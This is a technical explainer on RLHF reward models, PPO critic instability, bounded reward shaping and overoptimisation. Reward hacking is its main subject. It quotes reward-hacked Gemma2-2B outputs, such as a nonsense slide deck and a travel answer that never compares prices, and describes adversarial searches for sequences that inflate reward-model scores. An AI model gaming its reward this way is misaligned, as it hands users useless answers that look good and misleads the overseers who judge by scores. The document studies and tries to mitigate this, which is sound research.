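# Bounded and preference-based rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

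## How a reward model trains a language model, and where it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers, over many pairs. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply to "help me apologise to my sister", though most people can tell which of two replies is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

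Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described a well-known early recipe for instruction-following chatbots in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the team trained the SFT model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

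The language model being trained is the policy, and the frozen SFT model it starts from is the reference policy. The reward model's score for an answer is the proxy reward, a rough stand-in for what people prefer. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the preferences a reward model learns to predict are themselves noisy. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model on a public preference dataset, and it picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs.

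### From choices to scores

To get from "this one is better" to a number, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the chance that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

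The formula uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to every score therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged. If an answer about tax law scores 1 and an answer about soup scores 4, the soup answer isn't necessarily better, because the reward model could have added ten points to every answer about tax and fitted the labels equally well.

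Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0, which left the offsets between prompts unchanged. These offsets do no harm as long as training uses the scores linearly. They matter once training applies a nonlinear function to the scores, because an answer's position on the curve then depends on the arbitrary $C(x)$.

The scores also have no upper limit. An answer that scores five points higher than another has a 99.3% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores ten points higher has a 99.995% chance. These chances are the same for practical purposes, but an algorithm that maximises the raw score values the second five points as much as the first five.

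### One PPO step

The usual algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It needs four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a critic, which predicts from a partial answer how much reward is still to come. Fu and colleagues start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's developers did.

A step begins with a prompt $x$, to which the policy writes an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one). The reward model reads the finished answer and returns a single number. PPO, however, wants a reward at every token. The standard arrangement, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also follows, puts the score on the last token and charges every token for straying from the reference policy:

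$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r_{\text{RL}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus all tokens before $y_t$, while $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to $y_t$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere. The term $r_{\text{RL}}$ is the reward passed to the training algorithm. In plain RLHF it is the proxy reward $r(x,y)$, which a transformed score would replace.

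The first term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty can be slightly negative for a single token if the policy has made that token less likely than before, but its average over the policy's own answers is never negative. Its weight $\beta$ varies considerably between laboratories. Fu and colleagues set it to 0.005 in their main comparison. With that weight, a token that has become twice as likely adds about 0.0035 points to the penalty. A hundred such tokens add about a third of a point, which a modest rise in the proxy reward more than offsets. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* mostly used 0.05, with which the same hundred tokens would add three and a half points.

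Next comes the return, the total reward from token $t$ to the end of the answer:

$$G_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_l$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. Fu and colleagues set it to 0.999, so the first token of a hundred-token answer still receives about 91% of the final score.

A high return does not by itself mean that a token was a good choice, since the prompt may have been easy or the answer already going well. So PPO compares what happened with what the critic expected:

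$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{\,l-t}\, \delta_l$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of the return, and it counts as zero once the answer is over. $\delta_t$ measures how much that prediction needs correcting after one more token. The advantage $A_t$ adds up these corrections from token $t$ onward, and $\lambda$ (0.95 in the same runs) controls how quickly the weight on later ones shrinks. If the critic predicts 1 throughout an answer and the final score is 3, the last token gets an advantage of 2, and a token twenty places earlier gets about 0.7. Errors in the critic's predictions directly affect the advantage.

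Now the two networks update. The policy's loss is

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled tokens, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the answer, and the clip function holds the ratio $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Minimising this loss makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the incentive vanishes once a token's probability has moved by 20% in the favoured direction. Clipping therefore slows the policy down, but it puts no limit on where the policy ends up after thousands of batches.

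The critic, meanwhile, learns by ordinary regression on the returns:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s_t) - G_t)^2\big]$$

Because the error is squared, missing the target by ten points produces a loss a hundred times as large as missing it by one. Fu and colleagues keep the same order of operations but add some common stabilisers, such as rescaling the advantages within each batch and limiting how far the critic's prediction can move in one update.

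Advantage actor–critic (A2C) keeps the critic but omits PPO's clipping. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and uses group normalisation to compare each answer with others the policy generated for the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy directly on stored pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

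### Reward hacking as two curves

The steps described so far push the proxy reward up, but whether the answers improve has to be measured separately. Fu and colleagues track both the average proxy reward and the win rate on held-out prompts during training. The win rate is the share of prompts on which an outside judge prefers the policy's answer to the SFT model's.

The judge is another language model, DeepSeek-V3 in the first set of experiments and GPT-5-nano in the second. It scores each pair of answers in both orders, because an answer's position tends to affect the scores such judges give. The answer with the higher combined score wins, and a tie counts as half a win. Training does not optimise against this judge, so the win rate can fall while the proxy reward rises.

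Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the win rate stalls or falls. To someone who watches only the proxy reward, such a run seems to be going very well. If both measures drop together, the run has failed in a different way, which Fu and colleagues call reward collapse.

Fu and colleagues print two answers that Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, gave after PPO training on unshaped scores. The first prompt was a request for an introduction slide, an overview slide and any related content for a presentation on VLSI (the design of very dense microchips) in aerospace and defence. The answer includes the phrases "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "sculpting celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". Its sentences combine technical and space-related words without meaning anything, and it contains no usable slide.

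The second prompt was a request for help comparing the prices of trips to the Caribbean and to Las Vegas. The answer opens cheerfully and describes beaches, snorkelling, spa services, golf and horseback riding, but never compares the prices.

Anyone would soon notice that the first answer is bad. The second is fluent, friendly and on topic, so someone skimming a hundred samples could easily accept it. Reading a few outputs is therefore a weaker check than it seems, at least for reward hacking that produces verbose answers.

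### Earlier measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, had measured this divergence some years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calling it overoptimisation. Enough human labels to measure whole curves would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' scores from the gold model.

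It rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a smaller $b$ lets training run further before it does damage. Across proxy sizes $a$ hardly changed, while $b$ varied smoothly. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 of them the reward models did little better than chance.

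Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold curve turned downward. Gao and colleagues show that with such noise, if true quality is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true quality. That fraction is the variance of the quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. It can be small but is always positive, so the noise could flatten the gold curve but never turn it downward. The proxies' errors must therefore have had some other structure.

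The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, and it acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Their gold standard is a GPT-3 network, like the proxies, so a flaw common to both would have gone unnoticed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and related algorithms, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, so overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for it.

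### Two meanings of "shaping"

Fu and colleagues study a remedy they call reward shaping, which transforms the proxy reward before PPO uses it. The term also has an older, stricter meaning in reinforcement learning.

In the older sense, shaping means adding small rewards along the way to guide a learner towards a distant goal. This can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recalls a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and paid nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

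$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

with $\gamma$ the discount factor as before. Without discounting, whatever the cyclist gains by approaching the goal it pays back on the way out, so a full circle earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that such potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive constant, any other change may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the task.

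Passing a proxy reward through a sigmoid can change which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose a prompt's reference answer scores 0, one policy always writes answers that score 2, and another writes answers that score 0 half the time and 5 half the time. The second policy has the higher average raw score, 2.5 to 2. After the sigmoid, the first policy has the higher average, 0.88 to 0.75.

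Because the sigmoid is always increasing, it does not change the ranking of answers to that prompt. A policy free to write the top-scoring answer every time would still choose the same one. But the KL penalty keeps a real policy spread over many answers, and the sigmoid changes how much the policy gains by shifting probability from one answer to another. The 1999 guarantee therefore does not cover PAR or similar methods. If it did, they could not steer training away from the policy that the raw scores favour, which is their purpose.

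## How large rewards destabilise the critic

An inaccurate critic distorts PPO's training signal even when the reward model is right. Fu and colleagues suspect that unbounded rewards harm training largely by making the critic inaccurate. On their hypothesis, some answers earn very large proxy rewards, which makes the returns vary widely. The critic fits those returns by squared error, so a few extreme answers dominate its loss and its predictions become inaccurate. These errors carry over into the advantages computed from the predictions, and the policy takes steps that are too large.

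The critic's target also keeps moving, because the policy is trained to raise the proxy reward. In one of their A2C runs, with Gemma2-2B, the average proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 in some 2,000 steps and then fell to about 1.7 over the next 4,000. A critic that was accurate at the start had to relearn its predictions during the rise and again during the fall.

### A score of 20 where the critic expected 4

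Suppose a batch holds 100 answers and the critic predicts 4 for each of them. The reward model gives one answer 20, fifty answers 5 and the other forty-nine 3. This example ignores the KL penalty and discounting.

If the reference answer scores 4 on every prompt, the centred rewards are 16, 1 and −1. A sigmoid turns these into almost exactly 1, 0.73 and 0.27, and a critic trained on such rewards would predict about 0.5.

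| | Raw score | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reward of the extreme answer | 20 | 1.0 |
| Error on the extreme answer | 16 | 0.5 |
| Error on an ordinary answer | 1 | 0.23 |
| Ratio of the two errors | 16 | 2.2 |
| Extreme answer's share of the batch loss | 72% | 4.5% |

The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so the extreme answer produces a gradient 16 times as large as an ordinary one does. The ordinary answers also mostly cancel out, since fifty push the critic's estimate up and forty-nine push it down, but nothing cancels the extreme answer.

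Dividing every raw score by 32 would also have reduced the error of 16 to 0.5, but it would have shrunk the ordinary errors by the same factor and left the ratio between them at 16. Unlike rescaling, the sigmoid changes this ratio.

The critic uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a large correction for one answer shifts its predictions for others. Suppose its prediction for a similar prompt rises from 4 to 6, although the average answer there still scores 4. An answer that scores 5 then gets an advantage of −1 instead of +1, and the policy learns to avoid it even though it is better than average. Such errors don't average out over the tokens of an answer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) points out that the single final score enters every token's advantage, so the advantages are highly correlated and often share a sign.

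The extreme answer has an advantage of 16 at its last token. PPO's clipping does not limit the first gradient step on a fresh batch, because the ratio $\rho_t$ is exactly 1 then. The step therefore grows in proportion to the advantage.

*EVPO* (2026) provides some direct evidence for the link between critic and policy. Training the critic before the policy started to learn gave faster convergence and steadier training curves.

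### The critic-loss curves

Fu and colleagues found that the critic's loss during PPO training was smaller and much steadier with PAR than with raw scores. They attribute this to the bounded reward.

The smaller loss is weak evidence that the critic predicts better. Dividing all scores by ten would make a squared loss a hundred times smaller without improving the predictions. Under PAR, a critic that predicted 0.5 every time would have a loss of at most 0.25, apart from the KL terms. The steadiness of the loss is stronger evidence, but it is also partly a result of the 0-to-1 scale, which leaves little room for errors to spike.

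A fairer comparison needs a measure that does not depend on scale. The usual one is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1. *EVPO* notes that at zero or below, the critic's noise exceeds its signal and a constant baseline would do better. In *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), explained variance rose from −32 at the start of training to about 0.55 after 800 steps. At −32, the variance of the critic's errors was 33 times that of the returns. Across nine checkpoints, explained variance had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the critic ranked different attempts at the same maths problem.

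Comparing explained variance between the raw-reward and PAR runs would show whether the bounded reward improves the critic or only lowers its loss, which the loss curves can't show.

### What the usual safeguards leave unsolved

The unshaped PPO runs of Fu and colleagues were not naive. Besides rescaling the advantages and clipping the value loss, they limited the gradient norm to 5, and the proxy reward still parted company with the win rate. (Their A2C runs did not clip the value loss.)

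Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each advantage and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In the example above, the advantages are one 16, fifty 1s and forty-nine −1s, with a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 1.88. After normalisation, the extreme answer has an advantage of 8.4 and the ordinary ones have 0.44 and −0.62. These results would be the same if all the advantages were ten times as large, so normalisation removes the overall scale. But it only shifts and rescales the advantages, as *Start Classifying* (2026) also stresses, and it can't make an outlier less extreme relative to the rest. Here the outlier has roughly halved the signal from the other answers.

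Advantage normalisation also comes too late to help the critic. The critic's loss still uses the raw returns, so its target drifts as much as before. If the critic overestimates returns on hard prompts by two points and underestimates them on easy prompts by two, the errors may average to zero over the batch, and subtracting the mean then corrects neither.

Value clipping works on the critic directly. The loss becomes

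$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big((V - G)^2,\ (\tilde V - G)^2\big)\Big], \qquad \tilde V = \text{clip}(V,\ V_{\text{old}} - \delta,\ V_{\text{old}} + \delta)$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction made when the batch was collected. Once $V$ has moved more than $\delta$ towards its target, the second term is the larger one and the gradient vanishes. A common setting for $\delta$ is 0.2, which *T1* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, also uses. With that setting, the pull from the answer that scored 20 stops once the prediction passes 4.2.

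The first step still uses the full error of 16, because $V$ equals $V_{\text{old}}$ at that point. The limit also slows the critic's response to real changes in reward. If rewards rise by one point, a critic that moves 0.2 per batch needs about five batches to catch up. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same 0.2 is a fifth of the whole range. The limit therefore works much better when the scale of the rewards is known in advance, and *T1* fixes one global scale for its rewards.

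Gradient clipping scales down the gradient of a whole batch whenever its norm exceeds a limit. Every answer's contribution shrinks by the same factor, so the extreme answer still makes up the same share of the gradient, and the other 99 change the critic less than they would have if the extreme answer were absent. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) limits this effect by splitting each batch into four parts and clipping each separately, so that an outlier weakens the contributions of only the answers in its own part. However, each part's gradient is noisier because it averages over fewer answers.

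### The return-variance theorem

Fu and colleagues back the first link of the chain with a theorem. If every per-token reward satisfies $|r_l| < 1$ and the discount factor satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof is short. The return is a discounted sum of numbers smaller than 1 in size, so

$$|G_t| \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

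and $G_t$ lies in an interval of width $2/(1-\gamma)$. Popoviciu's inequality says that a variable confined to an interval of width $w$ has a variance of at most $w^2/4$, which it reaches by sitting at each end half the time. Putting in the width gives the theorem. (The paper's appendix misprints the inequality, with the width in the denominator, but the calculation that follows uses the correct form.)

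Fu and colleagues use a $\gamma$ of 0.999, which makes the bound 1,000,000 and the corresponding standard deviation 1,000. Raw scores in the single or double digits are far below that even without shaping, so the bound's numerical value does not distinguish the shaped runs from the unshaped ones.

It is so loose because the proof allows a reward of nearly 1 at every token, whereas RLHF pays once, at the end. Leave out the KL terms and call the final reward $R$, with $0 \le R \le 1$ and mean $m$. Since $R^2 \le R$,

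$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Discounting keeps the return between 0 and 1, so the same limit applies at every token. This bound is four million times tighter than the theorem's. It also holds at $\gamma = 1$, where the theorem gives no bound. Zhou and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *T1* all train with $\gamma = 1$.

KL penalties are small for each token but can add up over a response. At a KL weight of 0.005, a single token breaks the assumption only if the logarithm of its probability ratio reaches about 200, which is unlikely. But 500 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.5 reduce the return by 1.25 points, more than the entire range of the shaped reward. The standard deviation of the return is at most one half plus that of the summed KL penalties, and the second term may not be small.

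A single token can incur a large penalty when the KL weight is high. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that low-precision arithmetic can push probability ratios past a million in the first steps of training models with fewer than 200 million parameters. A ratio of a million adds a penalty of 0.07 points at a weight of 0.005 and 1.4 points at 0.1. It also lists long-tailed rewards combined with unclipped KL penalties as a cause of degenerate outputs.

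The proof does not depend on the sigmoid. It also holds for scores clipped to between 0 and 1, and for a constant reward of 0.5, which has no variance but gives the policy nothing to learn from. Low variance is useful only if the reward still differs between good and bad answers, which the theorem does not address.

### How video-game agents coped with large scores

The same problem arose for value networks in Atari games, where scores differ enormously from game to game. The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play from the screen by predicting the future score each action would bring. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward during training with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This limited the size of the error gradients, so the same learning rate could be used for all seven games tested. The drawback, acknowledged in the paper, was that the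 agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, thought the cost too high. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, yet the clipped agent valued it no more than a pellet. They also worked out why large targets are so awkward for a neural network. The gradient that reaches the lower layers is the error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the size of the targets. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

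PopArt, an alternative to reward clipping, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets and trains the network on $(Y-\mu)/\sigma$. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, it adjusts the last layer to keep the network's predictions in the original units unchanged. Across 57 games, typical gradient norms spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and almost four with clipped rewards. With PopArt, the norms for 95% of games fell within two orders of magnitude. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts.

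PopArt handles drift well because its statistics follow the targets, but it limits outliers only loosely. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, a normalised target can still reach 100 in either direction. More importantly for RLHF, PopArt changes only the units in which the critic learns, so the policy still pursues the same rewards. This suited Atari, where a ghost really is worth 1,600 points, but a reward model's score of 20 may not reflect the response's actual quality. Even in Atari, training on the true score did not always work better than clipping. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent rushed to shoot the mothership and ended up with fewer points than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved.

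Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, brought the question to PPO. The most effective of the tricks they tested was symlog, which has the critic predict a compressed return:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

In the running example, symlog cuts the extreme answer's error from 16 times to about 8 times that of an answer scoring 5. On Atari without reward clipping, symlog greatly improved PPO, and all the tricks together recovered nearly all of what plain clipping achieves. On physics tasks whose returns already lay between 0 and 1,000, the tricks made no difference or did slight harm. This kind of critic-side compression seems to help little once the reward itself has a sensible range.

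### Critics for language models since 2025

Most recent work on language-model critics uses already bounded rewards, such as 1 for a correct maths answer and 0 for a wrong one. This work suggests that bounding rewards leaves a fair number of the critic's problems unsolved.

Zhou and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3.5 family on maths problems with rewards of −1 and 1, on coding problems with graded scores, and on questions that require searching. All runs had value clipping and gradient clipping. Each of the four baselines, plain PPO among them, nevertheless collapsed on at least one task. Answers cut off at the length limit caused some of this. Much of the rest they trace to a property of the squared loss. For a prompt $s$, the expected squared size of the gradient at the critic's last layer is proportional to

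$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)$$

The first term is the critic's error in predicting a prompt's average reward, and it shrinks as the critic learns. The second is the spread of rewards among different answers to the same prompt, which training the critic does not remove. Later in training, the prompts with the most variable rewards therefore dominate the updates, even if the critic predicts their average rewards exactly.

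A sigmoid caps the second term at one quarter but does not make it equal across prompts. If the shaped rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 for one prompt and 0.04 for another, the first prompt contributes a hundred times as much noise. Zhou and colleagues divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, which they estimate from 16 or 32 answers per prompt. This change and the smaller critic batches kept all three of their repeated coding runs stable, while two of three runs without the changes collapsed. Because the method needs many answers per prompt, it would add a lot of computation to an RLHF run that samples only one.

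Another approach is to replace the critic's squared error with cross-entropy. *Start Classifying* divides the range of possible values into 101 bins and has the critic assign a probability to each. The training target is a distribution spread smoothly over the bins nearest the observed return, and PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value estimate. For each bin, the gradient at the output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so its magnitude is at most 1 however wrong the prediction is. This method needs a fixed range to divide into bins. Raw reward model scores have no fixed range, but passing them through a sigmoid bounds them between 0 and 1.

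On five maths benchmarks, this critic raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 15.9% to 18.7%. A critic with only two bins did no better than one trained with squared error, so classification alone does not explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues had less success with the same method. It beat plain PPO on search, 42.3 to 39.5, but lost on coding, 10.4 to 12.9, and narrowly on maths.

Li and colleagues think the critic gets too much of the blame. Their early runs, with between 2 and 16 updates on each batch of answers, failed with and without a trained critic. The policy's choices became either almost deterministic or increasingly random. Both problems lessened when they took a single gradient step per batch. Repeated updates can't explain every collapse, because Zhou and colleagues also updated the policy once per batch and still saw collapses, with a larger model and, on the coding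 task, much longer answers. Taking one step per batch is still the easiest thing to try when a PPO run is unstable.

Fewer studies test critics on the noisy learned rewards used in RLHF. *VRPO* (2025) limits how much information about the text reaches the critic's predictions, so that the critic filters out some of the noise. It outperformed PPO and GRPO under both rule-based and model-based noisy rewards. *DVPO* (2025) examines a more pessimistic design, in which several value heads make predictions and training uses the lowest. This suppresses abnormally high rewards and steadies the loss, but the predicted values collapse towards the worst case and lose most of their information.

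The critic also has a fault unrelated to reward size. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) estimated the true value of partial answers by completing each one many times. The true values changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat. Neighbouring tokens give the critic nearly the same training signal, and applying the value loss at only three well-separated points in each answer reduced the flattening and improved the trained policy.

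## Why extreme scores attract the policy, and what a bound can and cannot prevent

Even with a perfect critic, training would push the policy toward extreme scores. Training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the optimal policy can give most of the probability to an otherwise very rare answer if its score is high enough. This push comes from the objective, so it affects algorithms with and without a critic.

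### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective shows why. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Wang and colleagues derive their LSC transform from this result, which goes by the name of exponential tilting.

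The score appears in an exponent, so a high score can make a very rare answer common. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular answer with probability one in a million, that answer scores 20, all others score 4, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million, and gives it 90% of the time. If the answer scored 10 instead, the factor would be only about 400, and the policy would give it 0.04% of the time.

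The KL penalty does discourage this shift. Moving 90% of the probability onto a one-in-a-million answer increases the KL divergence by about 12 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), but it raises the average reward by 14.4. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the gain in reward grows in proportion to the answer's score. At $\beta = 1$, each extra point of score offsets the answer being another 2.7 times rarer.

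A sigmoid changes this sharply. If the reference answer scores 4, the shaped rewards are almost exactly 1 for the extreme answer and 0.5 for the others. The sigmoid's slope at zero is ¼, so dividing $\beta$ by 4 preserves the effect of small differences near the reference score. After this adjustment, the odds of the extreme answer rise by a factor of $e^2$, and it appears about seven times in a million answers.

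If the score of 20 reflected real quality, the raw optimum would be the right one. Whether it does depends on the reward model's errors, especially how often very large ones occur.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if its extreme values die away more slowly than any exponential:

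$$\lim_{u \to \infty} e^{au}\, P(X > u) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Their central theorem concerns a reference policy whose scores are heavy-tailed. However high a target one sets for the average score, and however small a KL budget, some policy meets both. To build one, pick a high threshold $u$ and raise the probability of scoring above $u$ to $c/u$, leaving the policy otherwise almost unchanged. The average rises by about $c$ or more, since a share $c/u$ of the answers now scores above $u$. The KL cost is at most about

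$$\frac{c}{u}\,\big(-\log P(U > u)\big)$$

When $U$ has a heavy tail, $-\log P(U > u)$ grows more slowly than any positive multiple of $u$, so the KL divergence needed to raise the mean score by a fixed amount approaches zero as the threshold $u$ rises.

For example, suppose scores exceed $u$ with probability $1/u^3$ and the goal is to raise the average by 10. With a threshold of 1,000, one answer in a hundred must score above it, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, one answer in 100,000 is enough, and the required divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats.

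A policy this close to the reference policy writes nearly the same answers. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is this small. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem covers language models because the score depends only on the finished text, and a token-by-token policy can be built to produce any chosen distribution of texts.

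The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues produced the failure in a PPO run with Pythia 1B, a small open model. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed error, based on how often "the" appeared, to get the proxy reward. They adjusted the KL penalty during the run to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later it wrote little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

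Light-tailed errors lead to the opposite result, provided they are independent of quality. If quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit.

It matters a great deal whether the reward model's error is independent of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes normally distributed errors, with a larger spread than quality itself, on answers with quality between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all answers with extremely high scores have quality between −1 and 1, so their average quality never passes 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1. Quality stops improving either way.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence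 between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall with reward models that may well have had light tails.

### Tail tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify because one outlier was possible evidence of a heavy tail.

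Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence it found was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.026. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by five standard deviations. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a better search might find a more damaging one.

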